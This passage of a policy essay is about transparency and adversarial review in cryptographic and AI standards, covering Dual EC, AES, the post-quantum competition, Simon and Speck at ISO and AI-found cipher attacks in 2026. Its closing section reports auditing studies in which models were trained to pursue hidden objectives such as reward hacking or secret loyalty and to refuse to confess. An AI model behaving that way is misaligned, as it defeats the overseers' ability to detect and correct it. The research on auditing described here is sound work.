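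A published procedure is also useless if nobody follows it. The BADA55 Research Team discovered that none of the Brainpool curves below 512 bits came from the procedure in the Brainpool standard, which apparently nobody had checked before.

None of this is evidence that the NSA rigged its curves. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the NIST review panel, wrote in 2014 that most experts thought it had not, though he wrote this long before the US agencies' unexplained guidance on elliptic curves in December 2026. Felten proposed that NIST generate new seeds in a public and demonstrably random way. This works best if everyone agrees on the procedure before the seed exists.

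An AI standards body could borrow the idea by drawing test questions at random after developers have submitted their models. Random selection would not help with the number of trials or the acceptable failure rate, because those choices need a justification.

### What NIST changed after 2013

NIST announced a review of its procedures in November 2013, two months after the press reports about Dual EC. An outside panel of seven experts reported the following summer. The panel praised NIST's candour, but it had little time and saw few original documents. NIST's correspondence with the NSA could be released only with the NSA's approval, and the NSA sent nobody to the panel's main meeting. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but that there was too little information to say whether it had been complicit.

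The panel also learned that some of the NSA's comments on draft standards had never entered the public record. Kelsey said in 2015 that authors had handled comments in different ways and that old drafts, notes and minutes were often hard to find. So even NIST struggled to reconstruct its own decisions.

NIST published its new rules in March 2016 as NISTIR 7977. They set out nine principles, including transparency, openness, balance and integrity, but the specific promises matter more:

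- NIST will publicly acknowledge any contribution that significantly affects a standard. If the NSA designed an algorithm, NIST will name the agency, even where the law protects the identities of its staff.
- Specifications of new algorithms will explain where any constants came from.
- NIST will post and publicly answer every comment it receives on a draft during a public comment period, and explain every substantive change.
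- NIST "will not knowingly misrepresent or conceal security properties".

The promise about constants addresses Dual EC most directly, because the NSA's account of how it generated the points would hardly satisfy that promise. The other commitments would have made less difference. For example, NIST guidelines must be open for comment for at least 30 days, but the Dual EC draft was already open for more than six weeks. NIST must also protect classified or proprietary comments, and it promises only to make "every effort" to summarise those that affect a standard.

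Kelsey doubted that new procedures could stop another Dual EC, and concluded in the slides, "These changes might help, but mostly they're not enough". Kelsey thought NIST also needed to hire more cryptographers, change its relationship with the NSA and recognize that serious attackers were targeting standards.

NIST's later record is mixed. It chose ML-KEM through a public competition, the method the panel favoured. But it also promised to review its rules every five years, so the first review was due in 2021. In May 2026 the newest item on the web page for NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* was the March 2016 announcement, which suggests that NIST had not revised them.

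In December 2026, US agencies issued their warning about encryption, and NIST did not name a weakened algorithm the next day. NIST can justify a short silence while operators repair their systems. But if it knows that one of its standards is affected, a long silence would be hard to reconcile with its promise not to conceal security properties.

### Open archives and closed committees

The IETF publishes its drafts, finished texts and mailing lists free of charge, so outsiders could check the counts in the ML-KEM dispute. But the archives don't have to show who pays the participants or why the chairs decided there was consensus.

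ISO, CEN and CENELEC open their drafts to public comment at the enquiry stage and sell most of their finished standards. Their working group discussions stay closed, so an outsider can object to a clause but usually can't find out who wanted it.

Defenders of closed meetings argue that people speak more frankly in private. An engineer may admit that a test is feasible, or that the employer's product would fail it, only if competitors and journalists won't read the remark. Kelsey gave this argument some support when he said that useful criticism often reached NIST informally and that some people did not want to comment in public. Preneel suggested allowing anonymous comments. But private candour helps only if it reaches the people deciding. Kelsey learned by e-mail in 2004 where Q came from, and this did not stop the standard. Committees could protect frank discussion by publishing summaries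 of the arguments without naming who made each remark, or by releasing full minutes after a delay.

Standards bodies also have a financial reason to restrict access. The consumer groups BEUC and ANEC note that these bodies are funded partly by sales of copyrighted texts, especially at national level, and partly by membership fees and public funds. If standards were free, someone would have to replace the lost sales income. This is a decent argument for charging for the final text, and perhaps for restricting late drafts that could replace it. It does little to justify closing the minutes, since few people would read them instead of buying the standard.

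The third reason is personal data, since a membership list names individuals. A committee could avoid most of the problem by publishing how many experts each company, consultancy or charity has sent, without their names. Those counts would have revealed seven colleagues in seven national delegations, if consultants had also had to declare their clients.

### The Public.Resource.Org ruling

On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether the public may read harmonised standards for free. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four of these standards under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public access to documents held by EU institutions. The Commission refused. The regulation lets institutions withhold documents to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest requires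 disclosure.

The Court found such an interest and annulled the refusal. It built on *James Elliott*, reasoning that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, people should be able to read them. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the ruling a landmark.

The judgment concerned only the Commission's duty to release documents it holds, and did not order the standards bodies to put their catalogues online. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), a statement issued the same day, stressed that the judgment leaves copyright in the standards intact.

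The Court also took no position on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants, as the European Ombudsman pointed out during the inquiry into the AI standards. The Commission's view that the ruling does not cover drafts is reasonable, but there is a separate case for publishing them. People need the finished text to obey the law or rely on it, but they also need the drafts and minutes to object while the committee can still change the wording, and to find out afterwards why it didn't.

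### What a duty to answer would add

Dual EC shows how little publication alone can achieve, since NIST did not heed public warnings about it for years. A passage reproduced by the blog Financial Cryptography (2014) credits an even older warning, about verifiable constants, to a researcher named Scott in 1999. Eleven years later, the company Certicom still claimed in a standard that, for its hashed constants, "no trapdoors can have been placed in the parameters".

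Critics may also run out of time. Preneel thought NIST had published so many documents that researchers had grown tired of reviewing them. A standards body that releases thousands of pages and waits for volunteers to review them may get no useful objections, and it shouldn't treat their silence as approval.

A duty to answer would require the committee to respond in writing to each distinct technical objection before publishing the standard. Steven Lipner, the panel member from Microsoft, recommended tracking concerns the way software companies track bugs, with managers checking at each milestone that none had gone missing. Ellen Richey of Visa wanted the answers in long or complex projects to be reviewed for quality.

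Under a requirement to publish reasons, NIST would have had to explain in 2005 why it was keeping the NSA's points in Dual EC. One reason was that existing products already used them. Preneel replied that two devices don't need matching random-number generators to communicate, so NIST could have allowed other points without breaking existing products. If NIST had published that reason at the time, somebody would probably have raised this objection before the standard came out.

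Requiring committees to answer objections does little if the answers are poor. ISO had to respond to comments on OOXML, but this did not ensure a real discussion, and NIST's 2007 reply to Bruce Schneier missed the concern that somebody *could* hold Dual EC's secret numbers. A useful rule would require the committee to state the objection in terms its author accepts, give a reason that others can check, and say what evidence would change its mind. Somebody other than the clause's sponsor should approve the answer.

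Such a duty would also give objectors something to appeal. Even an appeals body that considers only procedure can see that an answer is missing. In the example of the 300 trials, the committee could still decide that 3,000 would cost too much, but it would have to publish the cost per trial. A laboratory that could run the trials for less could then challenge the figure.

The European Commission could apply the same rule by refusing to cite an AI standard until it had received the objections to it and the answers given. It would also need to publish them, because its officials may not know enough about a test to recognise a bad answer.

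## Review by people trying to break the standard

A duty to answer objections is of little use if nobody raises any. Standards bodies can get objections through adversarial review, in which independent experts try to break a draft or published standard and make the results public. Cryptographers rely on this kind of review because they cannot prove that a practical cipher is secure. Their best evidence is that many capable people have tried to break the cipher and failed, but those failures are evidence only if the people had the full design, enough time and a reason to try.

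### How NIST chose AES

In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to propose a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard, whose 56-bit key had become too short. Entrants had to publish their designs, explain them, estimate their strength and give up royalties if they won. NIST accepted 15 ciphers in 1998 and asked the public to attack them.

The entrants included many of the world's best codebreakers, and each stood to gain if a rival's cipher was broken. When Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, was presented at a conference, cryptographers in the audience worked out an attack on it there. Others found serious weaknesses in two more entries, LOKI97 and FROG. NIST cut the field to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

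NIST gave its reasons in a long public report, which compared the finalists' security margins, among other things. These ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and the margin is the share of rounds that no known attack reaches. The best attacks on Rijndael with a 128-bit key reached about 7 of its 10 rounds, leaving a margin of 30%. Serpent, another finalist, had a larger margin but ran more slowly in software. NIST thought Rijndael's margin was adequate and liked its speed. Some cryptographers would have preferred Serpent, but they could see from the report that NIST had accepted a smaller margin in exchange for speed.

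### The post-quantum competition

NIST used the same method to find encryption and signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. It called for entries in December 2016 and received 82, of which 69 were complete. Researchers broke several within days of publication. NIST kept 26 for a second round in 2019 and 15 for a third in 2020, and named four winners in July 2022, including the scheme it later standardised as ML-KEM. After each round it published a report explaining which schemes it had kept and why.

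The share of entries that Bernstein counts as broken, 48%, comes to 33 of the 69. If NIST had picked one at random in 2017, it would have had an almost even chance of standardising a broken method. Most of those failures are a success for the competition, since they happened before anyone had to depend on the methods. Two happened alarmingly late:

- **Rainbow**, a signature method first published in 2005, was one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a key at its lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop.
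- **SIKE**, which Bernstein cites against using ML-KEM alone, moved on to a fourth round on 5 July 2022. Less than four weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core.

Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE used a theorem from 1997, published before SIKE existed. Few of the people studying SIKE knew that branch of geometry. Years of review are therefore a rough measure of safety, because much depends on who the reviewers are.

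NIST also consulted the NSA privately during the competition, and in 2022 Bernstein sued for records of those dealings. But an agency that wanted a weak algorithm to win would have had to pick one that hundreds of outsiders had failed to break. That is much harder than getting an unexplained pair of points into a draft, as happened with Dual EC.

### TLS 1.3 before release

Up to TLS 1.2 in 2008, the IETF mostly published each version of its web encryption protocol and left researchers to study it afterwards. They found one attack after another, including BEAST in 2011, Lucky Thirteen in 2013 and Logjam in 2015, and software makers had to patch systems that were already in use.

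The TLS working group did things differently with version 1.3. It went through 28 drafts between 2014 and 2018 and asked researchers to analyse them while the text could still change. Some wrote mathematical proofs. Others used software that searches through the possible sequences of messages for one that lets an attacker in. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues ran such a tool on the tenth draft, together with a planned feature that let a client prove its identity partway through a connection. It found this attack:

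1. A client connects to the attacker's server, and the attacker opens a separate connection to a bank.
2. The attacker resumes both connections in a way that makes them look the same to the client and the bank.
3. The bank asks for proof of identity, and the attacker passes the request to the client.
4. The client signs it, the attacker forwards the signature, and the bank now takes the attacker for the client.

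A person reading the draft could easily have missed this, because each step is harmless by itself. The group changed the design before publication.

The analysis missed at least one flaw. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that a device that shares a secret key with one partner could sometimes be tricked into connecting to itself. The earlier proofs had not covered a device that used the same key as both client and server. Still, the flaw was narrow, and TLS 1.3 has had far fewer security problems than earlier versions.

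### Simon and Speck at ISO

The sponsors of AES and TLS 1.3 wanted people to attack the designs. The NSA was less forthcoming about Simon and Speck, two ciphers it published in 2013. They are meant for devices with very little computing power, Simon for hardware and Speck for software. In 2014 the US national body proposed adding them to ISO/IEC 29192-2, the international standard for such ciphers.

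The NSA had not explained how it designed the ciphers. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* describes publishing a security analysis and the design decisions with a new cipher as mandatory best practice. Reviewers can then skip the attacks the designers have ruled out and compare any new attack with the strength the designers claimed.

Most public information about the meetings comes from experts who opposed the ciphers. By their account, the opposition began in 2015, when Germany and Norway objected while the United States and Russia were in favour. The next request for comments dropped the question of whether the standard should include the ciphers. At a meeting in Jaipur that October, a member of the NSA's design team said it was not the designers' job to provide a rationale. NSA designers also edited the draft, so they wrote the official replies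 to criticism of their own work. When experts questioned the ciphers' security in 2016, the editors answered that the decision to start the project "has already been made".

The proposal then went through three ballots of national bodies. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast.

| Meeting that considered the ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
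| Berlin, October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Wuhan, April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

After the first ballot, the NSA made some concessions. According to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a Reuters report, the American delegation handed out a 22-page explanation of the design and dropped the lightest versions, leaving only those that encrypt data in 128-bit blocks.

The explanation made things worse, because the experts checked its arithmetic. The NSA said that every version had a security margin of over 25%, and about 30% on average. Take the version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key, which has 68 rounds. The NSA's paper said that a basic attack could follow patterns through 37 rounds. It said that combining many patterns might add 50%, and that an attacker could gain something at the first and last rounds, which the experts put at one round each. So

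rounds reached = 37 × 1.5 + 2 = 57.5

margin = (68 − 57.5) / 68 = 15%

By the same method, no version of Speck had a margin above about 18%. The NSA then changed the 50% to 25% and said the first figure had been a very cautious upper limit. With 25%, the margin in this example is 29%, close to what the agency had claimed. The correction may have been honest, but the agency gave no derivation for either the 50% or the 25%.

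The experts also asked the NSA whether it had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. In Berlin the proposal had just enough votes, but the working group decided that sustained opposition remained and sent the draft out again, and it lost support. In Wuhan, 8 of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, 4 voted to continue and 4 abstained. The parent committee confirmed the decision to cancel.

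NSA eventually answered the second question in its *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, which it wrote after the project had closed. The paper states that the agency is "not aware of any cryptanalytic technique" that could exploit either cipher, and cites more than 70 papers of outside analysis in the ciphers' favour.

In November 2018, seven months after the rejection, ISO published two standards from a different subcommittee, SC 31, for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips that track goods in warehouses. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* argues that such tags have too little power and circuitry for most ciphers. ISO standards rarely take only seven months, so the work had almost certainly begun before the rejection, and this isn't a clear case of forum shopping. It is still awkward that an ISO standard offers buyers of radio tags ciphers that one group of ISO's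 cryptographers declined to endorse.

### Technical review or distrust

Nobody broke either cipher in full. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, told Reuters that he supported them for this reason. The working group wrote that cancelling the project was "not a statement about the security or the quality of the algorithms".

Distrust was strong. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said, "I don't trust the designers." According to iTnews, a German delegate asked how people could rely on ciphers from a source that had compromised an ISO standard a few years earlier. Opponents also presented the outcome in those terms, as in the title of Ashur and Luykx (2018), *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*.

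The delegations asked for a design rationale, which academic designers routinely provide. They also worried about small blocks, and in 2016 researchers had demonstrated a practical attack on web connections that used ciphers with 64-bit blocks. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive side, said there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the new ciphers.

Technical review probably led to the removal of the smaller versions, and distrust probably led to the rejection of the rest. The last ballot would have passed with one more vote in favour and one fewer against, and a designer with a clean record would likely have achieved that. Rejecting a cipher out of distrust isn't irrational, because its designer may know of an attack that outsiders haven't found. The designer's honesty is therefore relevant evidence, and the NSA's record of honesty was poor. NIST had learned from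 Dual EC that a committee can refuse a design without proving that it is weak.

The rejection may also have cost something. If the ciphers are sound, some makers of cheap devices lost a good option.

### Attacks after publication

Attackers keep looking for weaknesses after a committee publishes a standard, when the committee may stop reviewing it, and AI systems now look for them too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a further post-quantum standard. According to estimates in The Hacker News (2026), the attack reduced the work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger versions remained impractical. Claude took about 60 hours to develop and check the attack, with some help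 from a human researcher.

HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, though Anthropic had told them about it in June. Until recently, surviving four years of review meant that a few dozen busy specialists had not found a flaw. Old designs that passed such a review may need another one.

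Anthropic's next results, published on 30 November, were about lattices, the mathematical grids behind two standards that people already use, ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. Some lattices are structured, meaning they have a regular pattern that makes encryption faster. The main finding is a method that a large quantum computer could use to solve certain problems on structured lattices in far fewer steps than expected as the lattices grow.

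That last condition matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps on a lattice of size n, and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²):

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^5,120 |

The new attack is far better on the large lattice but useless on the small one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256 and get more security by using more blocks of that size rather than larger ones.

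Anthropic had shown its results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, so an expert assessment came out the same day. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than the best older attacks, which are already far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes the group as a newly formed panel of 21 experts and reports that Anthropic is now less confident in structured lattices over the long term.

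The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will affect the standards. It advises people to keep moving to post-quantum methods, choose the highest security level they can, and consider hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, tells current users to change nothing for now, because a hurried change is more likely to expose their data than the attack is. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

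The cr.yp.to blog (2026) had given a similar warning in June. It argued that earlier attacks had damaged ideal lattices, a closely related structured kind, so badly that no expert would now advocate them as a foundation for security. But Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and Anthropic found no better attack on the main systems that use them.

The panel also asked AI companies to report their failed attacks, including what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they spent on each. These reports would be very useful because, if a company publishes only the attacks that work, outsiders cannot tell a cipher that survived a thousand hours of attack from one that nobody tried to break.

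### Who may publish a break

The lattice results went from discovery to public assessment with little difficulty, unlike the other discoveries of 2026, which led the US agencies to issue their warning on 2 December. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards, and had reported them to the government. They wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but did not name any algorithm.

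By then such attempts had largely stopped at the big American companies. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

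Sam Altman of OpenAI defended the government's right to decide who sees such findings and when. Some delay is reasonable, because operators need time to replace a broken cipher before criminals learn how to exploit it. But a fixed delay is very different from requiring the government's permission to publish. The NSA's dual role in breaking and protecting encryption is a further concern. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes Christopher Soghoian's complaint that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". Under a first-look rule, the NSA, which supplied Dual EC's points, would learn of the next such flaw before the standards body did. Soghoian also thinks a halt would not work, and foreign laboratories would not have to observe one.

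### Planting faults to test an AI standard

An AI safety standard could face the same treatment. The committee would not ask reviewers whether the draft reads well. It would ask whether its tests catch systems that everyone agrees are faulty:

1. One team takes a set of models and trains a known fault into some of them.
2. A second team, which doesn't know which models are faulty, applies the draft's tests exactly as written.
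3. The committee compares the verdicts with the list of faults and publishes the misses and the false alarms.

Catching all 20 planted faults doesn't show that the tests are reliable, because tests that miss 14% of such faults would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Failures are more informative, because if the tests miss 12 of 20, the committee knows that it has a problem, whatever its members think of the wording.

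The closest experiment is an "auditing game" that Anthropic ran in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: getting high scores from the automated graders used in AI training, even by exploiting their mistakes. Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to find it. Three succeeded, using the model's training data and internal calculations, among other evidence. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and it failed. This is weak evidence because it involved only four teams and one fault, but it suggests that giving assessors only "appropriate" access, as a standard might, could determine in advance whether they find a fault.

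In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They trained models to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. Instead of human teams, they used an AI agent built on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

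| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a tool that uses a second model to write many varied openings for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a tool that pushes the model's internal calculations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The averages combine very different results. With its best tool, the agent found more than 80% of the behaviours that came from documents. The tools helped much less on models trained from example conversations, and the gains largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. A committee that tested its draft only on easy faults would therefore overestimate how well it works. Some tools also produced useful evidence but did not help the agent, because it ignored or misread that evidence. So a trial should test the whole procedure, including the people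 or agents who carry it out, not just each tool.

The result may now be too pessimistic, because models stronger than Haiku 4.5 could do the investigating. It may also be too optimistic, because the agent had ten guesses and knew that every model had something hidden in it, while a real-world assessor has to allow for the possibility that nothing is wrong.

Both experiments tested how well investigators do when they can choose their own methods. In a trial of a standard, investigators could use only the methods the standard specifies, which is harder. No standards body seems to have published such a trial of a draft AI standard. The European committee could have run one on its accuracy or robustness drafts with ordinary, inexpensive models.

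### Obstacles

**Access.** Anyone could download the AES candidates, but the most capable AI models are not publicly downloadable. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, whose weights are public. A committee could start the same way, but it could not be sure that tests that catch a fault in a smaller open model would also catch it in a model that is better at hiding it. To plant a fault in a leading model, the committee would need the developer's help.

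Academic cryptographers attack standards because a good break makes a career. Microsoft also offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE. Showing that clause 7 of a European draft lets a biased hiring system through does not yet bring similar recognition, and the work takes computing power as well as time. If developers pay for the work, they can also influence who does it. Public money or a levy could instead fund a prize for each fault that gets past the tests, which would reward reviewers for finding problems rather than for finishing on schedule.

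The non-disclosure agreements that evaluators sign could let a developer suppress an embarrassing result. But some results could be dangerous to publish, such as a way to hide a dangerous biological capability from the standard's tests. A committee could address both problems by agreeing in advance that reviewers will publish whether the tests failed and how often, but withhold the method for a fixed period.

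**What counts as a break.** HAWK's designers had claimed a specific strength, so anyone could see that the attack undercut it. AI standards seldom make such definite claims. Test results also vary for incidental reasons, so a developer could dismiss almost any failure as noise. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) note in a working paper, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, that the wording of questions can change a model's score substantially, and that one well-known test gave noisy results over ten runs of the same model.

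The committee can remove much of this difficulty by defining a break before the trial starts. For a hiring standard, a break might be a system that passes every test in the draft but wrongly rejects qualified disabled applicants at twice the rate of other qualified applicants, in a sample large enough to rule out chance. People will argue over the factor of two, but they will have to do so openly and before they know whose product fails.

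The trial would also need to be repeated, because developers learn to pass any fixed set of tests. Paskov and colleagues propose a permanent EU taskforce of vetted independent researchers to keep evaluation standards up to date, perhaps within the AI Act's scientific panel. They designed it to maintain tests for general-purpose models, but the same people could also try to break drafts from JTC 21.
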